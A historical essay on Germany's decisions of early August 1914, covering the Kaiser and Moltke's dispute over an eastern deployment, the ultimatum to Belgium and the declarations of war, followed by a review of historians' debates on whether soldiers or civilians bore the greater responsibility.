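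Moltke was on his way back to the General Staff when a message recalled him to the palace. He found the Kaiser, the chancellor, the war minister and several others in high spirits. "So we simply deploy the whole army in the east!" the Kaiser told him. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions, which took a full year of hard work to prepare. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without food instead of an army ready to fight. The Kaiser replied, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer!"

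Moltke also argued that a mobilised France would attack the German rear, and that Britain could not prevent this even if it wanted to. He eventually persuaded the Kaiser that the deployment had to be completed as planned. Afterwards, he said, the army could send as many troops east as the Kaiser liked. He asked for the French fortresses of Verdun and Toul as a guarantee. The day before, the government had planned to demand them, but the others now refused because doing so would show distrust of Britain.

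The telegrams confirm this compromise. At about seven o'clock the Kaiser wired King George V that "on technical grounds" his mobilisation had to go ahead on both fronts. If Britain guaranteed French neutrality with its fleet and army, he would not attack France and would employ his troops "elsewhere". In an earlier draft, the mobilisation had to proceed until all the troops had got off their trains, which matches what Moltke said he had conceded. Also at about seven, Bethmann Hollweg telegraphed Lichnowsky that Germany could no longer alter its deployment on the French border. He promised that German troops would not cross it before 7 p.m. on Monday 3 August, provided Britain had agreed by then.

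It is doubtful that Moltke told the Kaiser, as he later claimed, that France was already mobilising and that Berlin knew this. The German attaché's report of the French mobilisation order reached the Foreign Office only after nine that evening, and a General Staff bulletin with news up to four o'clock mentioned only French border protection. The staff may have heard by another route, but it is more likely that Moltke, writing three months later, added an argument he did not have at the time.

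The two men then clashed over Luxembourg. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the plan treated the duchy as part of the deployment area because of its railways, and the 16th Division was to occupy it as soon as Germany mobilised. Bethmann Hollweg said this must not happen, because it would threaten France directly and make the British guarantee worthless. Without consulting Moltke, the Kaiser told an adjutant to order the division to stay out. When Moltke protested that he needed the Luxembourg lines, the Kaiser told him to use others.

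Moltke went home and wept. His staff brought him a telegram confirming the order to the division, but he threw down his pen and refused to sign. He told Lieutenant Colonel Tappen to do what he liked with it, and then sat in his room doing nothing.

Some troops had already crossed the border. At about seven o'clock, five officers and a few soldiers of the 69th Regiment drove to the station at Ulflingen, in northern Luxembourg, where they wrecked the telegraph and tore up 150 metres of track leading towards Belgium. More men then arrived by car to fetch them back and said there had been a mistake. The party was probably recalled because of the Kaiser's order, though it had also come a day too early.

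The hope of British neutrality lasted into the evening. Another telegram from Lichnowsky, which arrived after six, suggested that Grey might offer neutrality even if Germany fought both France and Russia. The Kaiser wanted the Italian government told at once, because he thought fear of Britain was keeping Italy out of the war. Jagow asked the ambassador in Paris to "keep the French quiet for the time being".

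At about eleven the Kaiser summoned Moltke again and received him in his bedroom. The Kaiser handed Moltke King George's answer that "there must be some misunderstanding" about a suggestion Grey had made in friendly conversation. "Now you can do what you want," the Kaiser said. Moltke drove home and ordered the 16th Division into Luxembourg. Its leading troops crossed that night by bicycle, car and train, as *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) recounts, and met no resistance.

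The chancellor seems to have learned later than Moltke that the British proposal rested on a misunderstanding. After eleven he was still telling his ambassadors in Vienna and Rome that he hoped to accept it, and he told them of the misunderstanding only after midnight. If Moltke remembered the time correctly, the Kaiser released the army while his chancellor was still negotiating to hold it back.

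### Could the trains have gone east?

*Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts", 1925), by Hermann von Staabs, a general who had once run the General Staff's railway section, is the best-known challenge to Moltke. According to Weapons and Warfare, Staabs used tables and charts to show how four armies could have moved from the west to fight Russia. The military writer Peter Tsouras puts this at a million men in ten days, while other summaries of the book give about two weeks.

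Tsouras adds that Staabs learned of Moltke's answer only after the war and took it as an insult to his old department, the railway section. Staabs knew the section's work very well, but he was defending its reputation and had not made the 1914 timetable himself. Wilhelm Groener had run the section since 1912, and Staabs spent August 1914 commanding a division in East Prussia.

By a rough calculation, moving a million men east in ten days would have taken more than 2,500 trains, or over 250 a day. At 40,000 men to a corps, a million men made 25 corps, and each corps filled well over a hundred trains. German planners normally allowed about fifty military trains a day on a line, so the move would have needed at least five lines to the east running at full capacity. The General Staff doubted that the network could do this easily, which is why it was asking for new lines that summer.

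Timing was one strong point in Staabs's favour. On the evening of 1 August most of the army was still in its garrisons, waiting for reservists and horses, and the main movement to the frontier was several days away. The railway section would therefore have had a few days to start writing new orders for trains that had not yet left, rather than having to turn round hundreds already on the line. But it would have had to start without a current eastern timetable, whereas Staabs could work out his tables at leisure, with no risk that a mistake would leave a corps without its guns.

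Staabs also proposed a smaller move than the one Moltke had called impossible. The Kaiser had asked for the whole army to go east, while Staabs would have moved four of the seven armies in the west and left three to face France. His case suggests that Moltke could have offered the Kaiser part of the army, though it does not show that moving all of it was practicable.

Groener's judgement on the trains should carry more weight than Staabs's, because Groener was responsible for them in 1914. But Zuber notes that Groener criticised Moltke after the war for mishandling Schlieffen's plan against France. An officer who believed in that plan would hardly have recommended sending most of the army to Russia, even if he thought the railways could take it there.

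Moltke's own concession is further evidence that the railways could move large forces east. He told the Kaiser that this would be possible once the deployment was complete, and later that month he sent two corps from the west to East Prussia. He was right that a sudden change would cause chaos, but exaggerated if he meant that no large transfer was possible within the next few weeks. He thought the British proposal absurd from the start, so he probably did not expect to have to keep his promise.

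### Could the army have fought when it arrived?

Moltke's remark about an armed crowd without food concerned what would happen once the troops reached the east. An army needs ammunition, bakeries, hospitals and wagons in the right order, and its generals need to know where to go. Germany had no current orders covering any of this for a main offensive against Russia. Four armies would have arrived in provinces with depots prepared for only one.

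The Russians were making an attack harder still. In its bulletin of 1 August, the General Staff cited a growing number of reports that the Russians were withdrawing from the area west of the Vistula. It also listed breaks in the railways just across the border and described one line as thoroughly destroyed. German armies advancing into Russian Poland would have had to march away from their supplies to reach a retreating enemy.

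The German corps sent east would not have had to advance at once. Russia needed weeks to assemble its main forces, and the Austro-Hungarian army was gathering in Galicia. Corps that arrived in mid-August could have stayed on the defensive for a time while the staff sorted out their supplies. Moltke's prediction was sound for the first days but much less so for a month later. The main danger would have been in the west, where three improvised armies would have faced the whole French army if it attacked.

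### Was there a British offer to act on?

In his telegram to King George, the Kaiser referred to a British communication "offering" French neutrality. Lichnowsky had reported only hints from a private secretary and a question from Grey, and had said that he expected to learn more that afternoon.

Grey, the foreign secretary, talked mainly about Belgium when he met Lichnowsky. He also wondered whether Germany and France might face each other under arms, without attacking, while Germany fought Russia. Lichnowsky asked whether France would agree, and Grey said he would find out. Lichnowsky then told Berlin that there was no definite British proposal. The Kaiser read the report of the conversation the next day and, in a note beside Grey's idea, called him "mad or an idiot".

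King George explained that Grey and Lichnowsky had been discussing how to avoid fighting between the German and French armies while Austria-Hungary and Russia might still reach an agreement. This suggestion was meant to gain time and was not a British promise to restrain France. It would have required the German army to wait on the frontier, which its war plan did not allow.

France had not promised to stay neutral either. When Germany asked, its prime minister, Viviani, said that France would do what its interests required, and his answer reached Berlin soon after six. Tsouras claims that France's alliance with Russia obliged it only to consult, but overlooks the two countries' military convention.

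Even if Britain had made a real offer, Bethmann Hollweg's terms would have prevented an agreement. He wanted Britain to commit all its forces to guaranteeing French neutrality until the war with Russia was over, with Germany alone deciding when that was. Britain would have had to be ready to fight France at Germany's request.

### How far the Kaiser could stop the plan

The order to the 16th Division shows that the Kaiser could keep the army from crossing a border, whatever its timetable required. He gave a verbal command, an adjutant passed it on, and the troops stayed out of Luxembourg for some hours, although the chief of the General Staff refused to sign the order. The chancellor had asked for the halt, so a civilian also got his way on a military matter once the Kaiser supported him.

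The Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg stopped very little of the deployment against France, which continued all evening. Bethmann Hollweg's promise not to cross the French border before Monday evening did not delay the army, because its first major attack was due to begin in Belgium on Tuesday. The two men interfered with the plan only in Luxembourg, and Moltke feared that even this would throw the deployment into confusion.

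The Kaiser could forbid troop movements but could order only those already prepared. He gave up the idea of an eastern deployment because Moltke told him it was technically impossible, and nobody present could show otherwise. Moltke's account does not mention anyone sending for Groener to ask what the railways could do. Judging by Staabs's figures, such a conversation might have produced a partial alternative, though with a serious risk in the west.

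The news from London was false, which limits what the episode can prove about the war. If Moltke had agreed to turn the army east, he would have had to turn it back before midnight. Neither Britain nor France had offered the Kaiser a chance of peace with France, so the plan did not make him lose one that evening.

The Kaiser gave up the attempt quickly, however. King George had telegraphed that Grey would see Lichnowsky early the next morning to clear up the misunderstanding. The Kaiser could have kept the 16th Division out of Luxembourg until then, but he let Moltke decide. On 5 August, when the first attack on Liège seemed to have failed, he told Moltke that the advance into Belgium had brought him into war with Britain.

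## Who wrote the ultimatum to Belgium and the declarations of war

Between 1 and 3 August 1914, German envoys declared war on Russia, demanded free passage through Belgium and declared war on France. The General Staff drafted the demand to Belgium, where its war plan required German troops to be by 4 August. Civilian officials wrote both declarations of war, and the army and navy chiefs doubted that Germany needed to send them so soon.

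Many of the drafts survive in the files that the Auswärtiges Amt published, and the editors noted whose handwriting each correction was in. But the handwriting does not show what the men had said to one another beforehand.

### Moltke's draft and the sealed envelope

Moltke drafted the note to Belgium himself on 26 July, two days before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Four civilians revised it: Bethmann Hollweg, Jagow, the under-secretary Arthur Zimmermann, and Wilhelm von Stumm, who headed the Foreign Office's political department. They kept his main argument. On the evening of 29 July the Foreign Office sent the note to Below, the German minister in Brussels, in a sealed envelope that he was not to open until Berlin told him to.

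In the version the Belgian Government later published, Germany claimed to have reliable news that French forces meant to advance along the Meuse between Givet and Namur. It argued that Belgium could not stop them alone, so Germany had to enter first in self-defence. In return for friendly neutrality, Germany would guarantee Belgium's independence and possessions, leave at the end of the war, pay cash for supplies and make good any damage. If the Belgians resisted, particularly by using the forts on the Meuse or destroying railways, roads and tunnels, Germany would treat them as enemies. These were the kinds of resistance most likely to stop the Liège coup and the armies behind it. The English text in *German Request for Free Passage through Belgium, and the Belgian Response* ends with the "distinct hope" that Belgium would prevent such incidents.

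Shortly after two in the afternoon on 2 August, Jagow telegraphed Below to open the envelope and deliver the note at eight that evening, German time. He also told Below to leave out a sentence offering to look kindly on Belgian claims to French territory. Jagow probably removed it because it clashed with Bethmann Hollweg's promise to Goschen on 29 July that Germany would take no French territory in Europe.

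Jagow also cut the time for an answer from 24 hours to twelve. Moltke had proposed the shorter limit in a list of diplomatic requests that he sent to the Foreign Office the same day, because he had to know the Belgian answer by 2 p.m. on 3 August. If the diplomats thought twelve hours impossible, they could adjust the time of delivery instead. The change apparently came late, since Zimmermann had initialled a parallel telegram to The Hague on 31 July and another official, Frederic von Rosenberg, added the twelve hours afterwards. The written note to Belgium contained no time limit, so Below must have stated it separately. The British protest of 4 August, in *Weltkrieg und Zusammenbruch*, confirms that it was twelve hours.

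The haste came from the plan to attack Liège. Jagow told Below to telegraph the Belgian answer to Berlin and also to send it by car, preferably with the military attaché, to the Union Hotel in Aachen for Emmich, who commanded the attack. But the Belgians had to answer by eight in the morning, six hours before Moltke needed to know, so Jagow could have given them a little longer.

Jagow himself also added instructions for Below to suggest that the Belgian army withdraw to Antwerp and to offer German protection for Brussels against unrest. Below also had to give the impression that all his instructions had arrived only that day. In an earlier draft, Rosenberg had changed the supposed date of one of them from "yesterday" to "today" and back again. The deception hid that Germany had prepared the note before France mobilised.

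Below had reassured the Belgians until the last moment. Davignon, the Belgian foreign minister, wrote in a dispatch of 2 August that Below had told him he had no instructions to make an official statement, but that the Belgians knew his personal opinion of how safe they could feel. The envelope was already at Below's legation, though he may not have known what was in it.

Berlin had been warned of the consequences of violating Belgian neutrality. Lichnowsky telegraphed from London that British neutrality would probably depend on Belgium. His telegram arrived before noon on 2 August, about two hours before Jagow's order went out. The same day the Kaiser wrote on a report from Rome that if Germany did not respect Belgian neutrality, Britain would attack and Italy would desert, and added, "that is the situation in a nutshell!" The files do not show that he tried to stop the note.

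The Belgians refused at seven the next morning, Brussels time, just as the deadline expired. They pointed out that the plan Germany attributed to France contradicted a formal French promise of 1 August.

The military largely wrote the ultimatum to Belgium. Moltke supplied its argument and the shorter deadline. But the civilians chose to present it, and the Foreign Office devised the false account of when Below received his instructions.

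### Was France about to march through Belgium?

Moltke cannot have had reliable news of a French advance on Namur when he drafted the note, because no French army was yet assembling. France did not order mobilisation until six days later.

The General Staff had found no sign of such an advance by 1 August either. In that afternoon's bulletin, which the Auswärtiges Amt printed, staff officers reported "nothing new" from Belgium and placed the French frontier troops opposite Lorraine, in the Vosges and near Belfort, all well south-east of Givet.

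Moltke's list of 2 August is further evidence against the claim. In it, he predicted that France would probably march into Belgium as the protector of Belgian neutrality once Paris heard of the German demand. Yet his own note presented the German invasion as a response to a French one.

Jagow told Below to assure the Belgians in the strongest terms that the news was beyond doubt, whatever Paris had promised. He also wanted the British told that Germany had "certain" information that French troops were massing on the Belgian border.

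In Jagow's defence, German officers had long expected the French to advance through Belgium, and Joffre had wanted to. In its promise of 1 August, France also reserved the right to change its attitude if another power entered Belgium first. These were reasons to fear a French advance at some point in the war, but the German government claimed to know of one already planned.

A more specific report arrived too late to explain the note. On the afternoon of 2 August, army headquarters in Koblenz passed on a story that eighty French officers in Prussian uniform had tried to cross the German border in twelve cars near Walbeck, by the Dutch frontier. Jagow reported this to Brussels, The Hague and London as the gravest conceivable breach of neutrality, but several hours earlier he had already ordered Below to deliver the note.

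### The declaration of war on Russia

Foreign Office officials began drafting the declaration of war on Russia on 31 July, the day of the German ultimatum to St Petersburg. Count Mirbach, a counsellor, wrote the first version in French. In it the Kaiser accepted a war that Russia was forcing on him. Stumm corrected the draft in pencil, and Jagow gave it its final form, in which the Kaiser "takes up the challenge" and considers himself at war. The Auswärtiges Amt's editors record no soldier's handwriting in any version.

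The General Staff probably did influence the hour of delivery. On a similar draft for France, Rosenberg noted that the staff had asked him directly to set six o'clock on 1 August as the latest time for delivery. He warned the chancellor that the French might still have time to answer then. The draft for Russia went through the same corrections. Under the final version, the German ambassador in St Petersburg, Count Pourtalès, was to deliver it at five.

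Bethmann Hollweg's main reason for declaring war seems to have been legal. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbade a state to open hostilities without a declaration of war or a conditional ultimatum, and he also needed the Bundesrat's consent. At about midday on 1 August, before he had an answer from either Russia or France, he asked the Bundesrat to approve war with both if their answers were unsatisfactory, and it agreed unanimously. He wrongly told the members that his ultimatum to Russia had mentioned what German mobilisation meant.

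The war minister, Falkenhayn, wrote in his diary that he asked Jagow to prevent the declaration of war on Russia, which he thought premature and foolish, and that Jagow answered that it was too late. Tirpitz recalled in his memoirs that Bethmann Hollweg justified the declaration by saying that the army wanted to send troops across the frontier at once, but that Moltke denied needing it. Tirpitz disliked the chancellor and was writing after the defeat, but his account fits the war plan. In the east the army only had to protect East Prussia and could have waited for Russia to attack. Austria-Hungary, the ally that Germany was supposed to be defending, did not declare war on Russia until 6 August.

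The plan still helps to explain the chancellor's hurry. Germany was about to attack France over a quarrel with Russia, and it could not justify this publicly unless it was also at war with Russia. Moltke could ignore this problem, but Bethmann Hollweg had to explain the war to the Bundesrat, the Reichstag and Germany's allies.

The delivery of the declaration of war on Russia was chaotic. Berlin did not know whether Russia would refuse the ultimatum or ignore it, so officials put wording for each case into the text, one above the other. Pourtalès handed over both versions, but his report never reached Berlin. Late that evening the Kaiser, who did not know whether he was at war, telegraphed the Tsar asking for an immediate answer. At Bethmann Hollweg's suggestion, he also asked that Russian troops stay behind the frontier. Early the next morning Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, telephoned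 Pourtalès to ask what the request could mean after Germany had declared war. Pourtalès could only suggest that the Kaiser had sent the telegram a day earlier.

In Berlin, before dawn on 2 August, Tirpitz demanded a written statement on whether the navy could begin operations against Russia. Jagow replied at about six that Germany and Russia were at war because Russian troops had crossed the border. The General Staff had just reported Cossacks advancing on Johannisburg, in East Prussia. The diplomats had insisted on a formal declaration of war, but they could not tell whether it had been delivered, so they relied on a border raid instead.

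The declaration also damaged Germany's position abroad. The Italian foreign minister, San Giuliano, told the German ambassador that this was a war of aggression and that Italy therefore had no duty to join it. Lichnowsky reported that the declaration had made a bad impression in London, where people believed the Tsar had still been trying to mediate. Bethmann Hollweg had spent the crisis trying to make Russia look like the aggressor, and his own declaration made this harder. Falkenhayn had given him better political advice on the declaration, but he did not follow it.

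### The declaration of war on France

Rosenberg also drafted a declaration of war on France on 31 July. Jagow, Bethmann Hollweg and Otto Hammann, the Foreign Office's press chief, revised it after France declined to promise neutrality. They argued that a mobilised France could attack Germany from behind at any time, and that Germany could not let France choose the moment. This was close to the General Staff's real reason for attacking. They did not allege any French attack on German soil. But Rosenberg filed the draft on 3 August without sending it.

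The military had asked for a delay in declaring war on France. On the morning of 2 August Bethmann Hollweg told the Kaiser that the War Ministry and the General Staff agreed there was no military need to declare it that day. He was waiting "in the hope that the French attack us". His officials nearly spoiled this plan. At about six Jagow had sent Baron von Schoen, the ambassador in Paris, instructions about French merchant ships for when he declared war. About three hours later the chancellor sent an urgent telegram making clear that Schoen was not to declare war yet.

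In his list of the same day, Moltke argued for waiting to declare war on France because he wanted the French to start the war. He expected popular feeling to force the French government into hostile acts, and he insisted that the declaration and the demand to Belgium did not depend on each other. He was probably answering Bethmann Hollweg, who, according to Tirpitz, thought he could not present the demand to Belgium without declaring war on France.

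The army's timetable limited how long this waiting could last. On the morning of 2 August the Admiralty Staff told the fleet to expect hostilities against France the next day. German troops were to enter Belgium on the 4th to attack France, with which Germany was still formally at peace. The French kept their troops back from the frontier and did not attack, so Bethmann Hollweg had to find another reason for war within a day.

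On the afternoon of 2 August, Jagow told Rome that, according to the Third Bavarian Army Corps, French airmen were dropping bombs around Nuremberg. He called this a French attack that obliged Italy to fight. At half past one that night, Below took a similar story to Baron van der Elst, the senior official at the Belgian foreign ministry. According to the Belgian Government, van der Elst asked where the bombs had fallen, and when Below replied that they had fallen in Germany, van der Elst said he could not see why Below was telling him.

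The chancellor's telegram to Schoen on 3 August listed French border crossings as well as air attacks, but it arrived so garbled that Schoen had to work from the parts he could read. The declaration he delivered that evening accused only French airmen. It falsely claimed that one had tried to destroy buildings near Wesel, that others had flown over the Eifel hills, and that bombs had fallen on the railway near Karlsruhe and Nuremberg. In 1916 the Nuremberg city authorities confirmed that no bombs had fallen there.

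Army commands had supplied many of these stories, but the diplomats spread them without checking. Late on 2 August Jagow asked his ambassador in Rome to publicise a report that a French doctor had tried to infect wells near Metz with cholera. The next day Stumm noted that the General Staff had found the story to be a wild rumour. The General Staff urgently asked the Foreign Office not to use such reports until it had checked them.

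Jagow knew just as little about what German troops were doing. When a British official told Lichnowsky that German troops had crossed the French border near Nancy, Jagow wrote on the telegram that someone should ask the General Staff whether any had. A German patrol had crossed the border on 2 August and killed a French corporal at Joncherey, near Belfort.

Civilian leaders, rather than the military, were mostly responsible for the declaration of war on France. The war plan set the latest possible date, but Bethmann Hollweg and his officials chose to declare war and to justify it with reports that nobody had verified.

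### Moltke's requests of 2 August

Moltke's list of what he called "military-political" points extended far beyond Belgium and France to most of Europe and parts of Asia. He wanted Turkey to declare war on Russia as soon as possible and Sweden to threaten Finland, which it might then regain. Germany could promise Japan anything it wanted in the Far East. If Britain joined the war, Germany should try to start revolts in India, Egypt and South Africa. Even one cavalry division from Italy would be enough, because he mainly wanted the Triple Alliance to appear united.

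Some of these suggestions were already Foreign Office policy. Bethmann Hollweg had authorised an alliance with Turkey on 1 August, and Jagow had sounded out Japan. The officials did not take every suggestion seriously. Mirbach wrote beside Moltke's proposal for joint Persian and Turkish action against Russia that it would lead to an endless and fruitless exchange of ideas between two overcautious governments.

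On the same day Moltke dictated a note to Luxembourg, which German troops had just occupied. The Foreign Office had already sent its own explanation and told the General Staff so by telephone. The chancellor's assurance that the occupation was not a hostile act made a German general, Fuchs, hesitate to arrest senior Luxembourg officials as ordered. He asked Berlin what to do, and the General Staff promised to put the matter right.

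Moltke had much more influence on what Germany told Britain about Belgium. He wanted London to hear that Germany would preserve Belgium's integrity even if the Belgians fought, and that the invasion was only "an act of self-defence against French threats". Jagow used almost the same words in his telegram to Lichnowsky that afternoon. Moltke had asked for the message to reach London at the same time as the note reached Brussels, but Jagow held it back until the next morning. The promise contradicted the note to Belgium, in which Germany warned that if the Belgians resisted, arms would decide their future relations with Germany.

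Moltke's list also includes his answer to Lichnowsky's telegram of that morning, which had been copied to the General Staff. Lichnowsky had written that Britain might stay neutral if Germany respected Belgian neutrality and treated a defeated France with moderation. Moltke replied that Germany could promise moderation without reservation, because it needed only to defeat France, not destroy it, and British neutrality was worth that concession. He did not mention the condition about Belgium.

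## How historians divide responsibility between soldiers and civilians

The papers of early August 1914 implicate both soldiers and civilians, because Moltke drafted the demand to Belgium and civilian officials drafted both declarations of war. Germany's share of the blame for the war had been in dispute since 1919. How to divide that share between the army and the government became a separate subject after 1956, when Gerhard Ritter published the Schlieffen memorandum. Political scientists took it up in the 1980s because they feared military plans might pull governments into a nuclear war.

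### Ritter's divided state and Fischer's united one

Ritter (1888–1967) was a conservative German historian and First World War veteran. His history of German militarism, *Staatskunst und Kriegshandwerk* (roughly "statecraft and the craft of war"), argued that the craft of war had overpowered statecraft. In his view, a statesman should treat force as one means among several and consider the peace that will follow. Schlieffen and Moltke planned the quickest way to beat France and left the diplomats to deal with the consequences. Ritter thought that Bethmann Hollweg wanted to avoid a general war in July 1914 but could not hold out against generals whose only plan would fail if he waited.

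Good evidence supports Ritter's thesis. The chancellor had no authority over the war plan, the General Staff apparently hid the planned surprise attack on Liège from him until the last days of July, and Moltke undercut him in Vienna on 30 July. But the thesis explains less well how civilians used the powers they had. They promised Austria-Hungary support while Moltke was away, turned down mediation in late July, and declared war on Russia although the war minister thought it foolish.

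Desmond Williams raised a similar objection in The Spectator in 1958. He thought Ritter was unfair to Schlieffen, and he called the Kaiser and the Foreign Ministry the "real blunderers". Yet he traced their errors to a political system that gave the military the first and last word, which is close to what Ritter had said.

Fritz Fischer, a historian at Hamburg, argued in *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961), published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, that civilian and military leaders were united in wanting Germany to dominate Europe and so become a world power. In his view, Bethmann Hollweg knowingly risked a continental war in July 1914 to achieve this. In *War of Illusions* (1969), Fischer went further and argued that the leaders had been working towards war since December 1912. If he was right, the war plan did not trap the government, because it served a purpose the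 government already had.

Fischer is most convincing on the crisis itself. German officials kept urging Vienna to hurry, and they passed on British proposals without supporting them. The political scientist Jack Levy rejects Fischer's overall conclusion, but in Goertz and Levy's collection on how to explain wars, he agrees that Berlin encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia rather than merely allowing it to.

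The claim about December 1912 has fared worse. Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, including John Röhl, discussed it in an online round table in 2014. Röhl had found the full diary account of the Kaiser's meeting that December and shown Fischer his article before publication. He says Fischer misread the meeting, because the Kaiser and his officers backed away from war that day and did not set a date for a later one. Thomas Otte added that Germany made no systematic preparations afterwards and barely coordinated with Vienna. In his view, German leaders miscalculated in 1914 because they had no plan of action.

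Fischer and his followers also argued that Germany's elites hoped a victory would strengthen them against the Social Democrats. Jarausch cites evidence against this. Goschen, the British ambassador, wrote privately that the financial and industrial classes were "dead against a war in any shape". According to Riezler's diary, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was appalled by the "nonsense" of a conservative leader who reportedly expected war to restore the patriarchal order. This evidence doesn't prove what every industrialist or landowner hoped for, but the diary makes it unlikely that Bethmann Hollweg himself chose war to counter socialism.

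### Two disputed documents

Fischer emphasised the September Programme, a list of provisional peace terms that Bethmann Hollweg sent to his deputy, Clemens von Delbrück, on 9 September 1914. Belgium was to become a vassal state and Luxembourg part of the German Empire. France would lose the iron-ore field of Briey and perhaps a strip of its Channel coast, and a customs union would tie much of Europe to the German economy. Röhl, in the round table by Levy and colleagues, quotes the programme's general aim as "security for the German Reich in west and east for all imaginable time".

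The September Programme shows that five weeks into the war Bethmann Hollweg was ready to end Belgium's independence, so he cannot be described as a man of peace whom the soldiers forced to act against his principles. But the programme is weak evidence about July. He approved it when a German victory still seemed close, whereas on 29 July he had offered to take no French territory in Europe.

In March 1915 the chancellor told a Danish envoy, Hans Niels Andersen, that Germany had not gone to war for conquest but that the nation would no longer accept a peace without compensation. Röhl takes this as a sign that Germany's leaders would not give up the aims for which they had started the war. But the remark fits just as well with aims that grew after the fighting began.

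Riezler talked to the chancellor almost daily, so his diary should be better evidence of motive. But Röhl reports that someone destroyed its first thirty volumes, covering 1911 to 1914, probably as late as the 1950s or early 1960s. The 1972 edition's text for July 1914 is, in Röhl's view, one that Riezler wrote later to excuse German policy. Röhl also accuses German officials of purging the files long before the diary volumes were destroyed, beginning in the Foreign Office's war-guilt section under the younger Bülow, whose chronology of the crisis favours Germany.

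Even a rewritten diary can be useful evidence, because a writer who wanted to excuse the chancellor had no reason to invent his warning that an attack on Serbia could lead to world war, or to have him call the policy "a leap in the dark". The passages about his scruples deserve more doubt. A similar admission by Bethmann Hollweg in February 1918 also gives the diary some support. According to Jarausch, in the same conversation in which he complained about the military, Bethmann Hollweg conceded that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

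### The chancellor's calculated risk

Konrad Jarausch took a position between Ritter and Fischer. He thinks Bethmann Hollweg himself chose a dangerous policy for defensive reasons. On 8 July Riezler recorded the chancellor's reasoning. If war came over an Austrian quarrel in the east, Austria-Hungary would certainly fight and Germany would have a chance of winning. If the Tsar backed down or France was frightened, Germany might split the Entente. Doing nothing seemed worse to him, because Russia "grows and grows".

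Only a month earlier, the chancellor had told the Bavarian envoy, Count Lerchenfeld, that he rejected a preventive strike because it would topple several thrones. To explain the change, Jarausch points to the shock of the murders and to pressure from the Kaiser and from Count Hoyos, the Austrian diplomat who brought the request for support. He also mentions that Arthur Zimmermann, the under-secretary at the Foreign Office, received two General Staff studies, one on Russia's railways and one on its growing power, the day before he first met Hoyos.

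The studies suggest a different kind of military influence from the one Ritter stressed. By 5 July the army had supplied a forecast that made waiting look more dangerous than acting, and the chancellor had no other body of experts who could check it, so nobody had to force a timetable on him. He still made the decision himself. When he told Delbrück on 9 July about the planned ultimatum to Serbia, Delbrück answered, "That means war", and the chancellor replied that he thought the conflict could be confined to the Balkans.

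Otte doubts that "calculated risk" is the right name for this, arguing that several men made separate calculations and never took a collective decision. Jarausch similarly calls the policy of 5 July a "tenuous compromise" in which the generals could hope for a larger war while the diplomats tried to prevent one.

A worse flaw in the calculation was that the German plan began with an invasion of Belgium, so the continental war Bethmann Hollweg was prepared to risk was very likely to become the world war he feared. Jarausch cites a 1921 article as showing that the chancellor knew the plan in general but did not grasp its full diplomatic consequences. He could have considered them from December 1912 onward, so the plan limited his choices in July partly because he had not taken it into account when he gambled.

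Jarausch is too generous to Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg about the last days of peace. He writes that Germany decided to declare war on Russia and France and to invade Belgium despite the chancellor's strongest protests. The drafts and diaries suggest otherwise about the declarations, which the army and navy chiefs wanted to delay.

### Moltke's pressure and the civilians' consent

Older writers often portrayed Moltke as a sick and nervous man who lost control of events. His biographer, Mombauer, holds him more responsible, arguing that he repeatedly pressed for war although he knew his plan had only a slim chance of success, and that he helped bring the war about.

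In *The Cult of the Offensive*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984) quotes Jagow's later account of a talk with Moltke in the spring of 1914. According to Jagow, Moltke expected Russia to complete its armaments in two or three years, saw no alternative to a preventive war, and proposed that Jagow's policy should aim to provoke one soon. Jagow wrote this after the defeat and had reason to blame a dead general. But Röhl cites separate evidence that Moltke and Conrad, meeting in Karlsbad on 12 May, agreed that conditions were still favourable and that their countries should, if necessary, begin the war on a suitable occasion. Röhl also quotes a wartime letter in which Moltke called it "this war which I have prepared and initiated".

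The Karlsbad meeting also partly supports Ritter, because the two generals agreed that the statesmen could not yet be "won over for any energetic measures". Seven weeks before the murders, the soldiers wanted a war but thought the civilians did not. Moltke's wish for war explains why he urged haste at the end of July and encouraged Austria-Hungary to refuse a compromise, but not why the Kaiser and the chancellor gave the promise of 5–6 July while he was away. Chiefs of staff had asked for preventive wars since 1875, and governments had always refused.

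The civilians had not always restrained the generals either. In the round table by Levy and colleagues, Röhl described a document he had just found about the crisis of November 1912. Bethmann Hollweg told the heads of the South German governments that if Austria-Hungary had to fight for its position as a great power, "regardless of the cause", Germany had to stand beside it. An Austrian attaché reported that Moltke had insisted on the strong words. Röhl adds that the chancellor and Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, then foreign secretary, had spent the early part of that month persuading a reluctant Kaiser to support Austria-Hungary. The chancellor had therefore already chosen the policy when Moltke influenced the wording of the speech.

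Oliver Stein, who wrote the entry on German war planning in 1914-1918-online, uses the civilians' behaviour to argue against Ritter. Chancellors controlled armaments policy and dismissed requests for preventive war, and Stein thinks Schlieffen probably lost his post for making such a request in 1905. Stein concludes that the chancellors were not helpless and submitted to the army's operations plan voluntarily. The surviving documents do not support his word "explicitly", but his argument against Ritter does not depend on it, because a chancellor who knows that his army will invade a neutral country and does nothing about it for nineteen months has accepted the invasion.

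Stein attributes the civilians' submission to a "militarism of sentiment" (Gesinnungsmilitarismus), meaning that civilians had adopted military ways of thinking after the victories that unified Germany. Bethmann Hollweg's plea that a layman could not judge military necessity is a good example. If Stein is right, the General Staff did not have to overcome opposition from the statesmen, who already believed that the plan was not theirs to judge.

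### Responsibility outside Berlin

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) moved the argument away from Germany. Clark traces how decisions in Belgrade, Vienna, St Petersburg, Paris, London and Berlin affected one another, and he refuses to blame any one government. He gives much more weight than Fischer did to the Serbian officers behind the assassins, French support for Russia in the Balkans, and Russia's early military measures.

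Clark's book sold more than 300,000 copies in Germany. In the round table by Levy and colleagues, Röhl complained that Clark had left out much of the evidence of German intentions. The other three scholars partly agreed that responsibility extended beyond Germany. Levy accepted that leaders in Vienna had their own reasons for war and could not have been pushed into it. He quoted the historian Samuel Williamson's remark that France gave Russia a blank cheque too, and that the two countries together gave one to Serbia. Otte thought that all the powers shared some responsibility but rejected the idea that they had sleepwalked into war. He called the Germans "criminally stupid" rather than criminal in their intentions.

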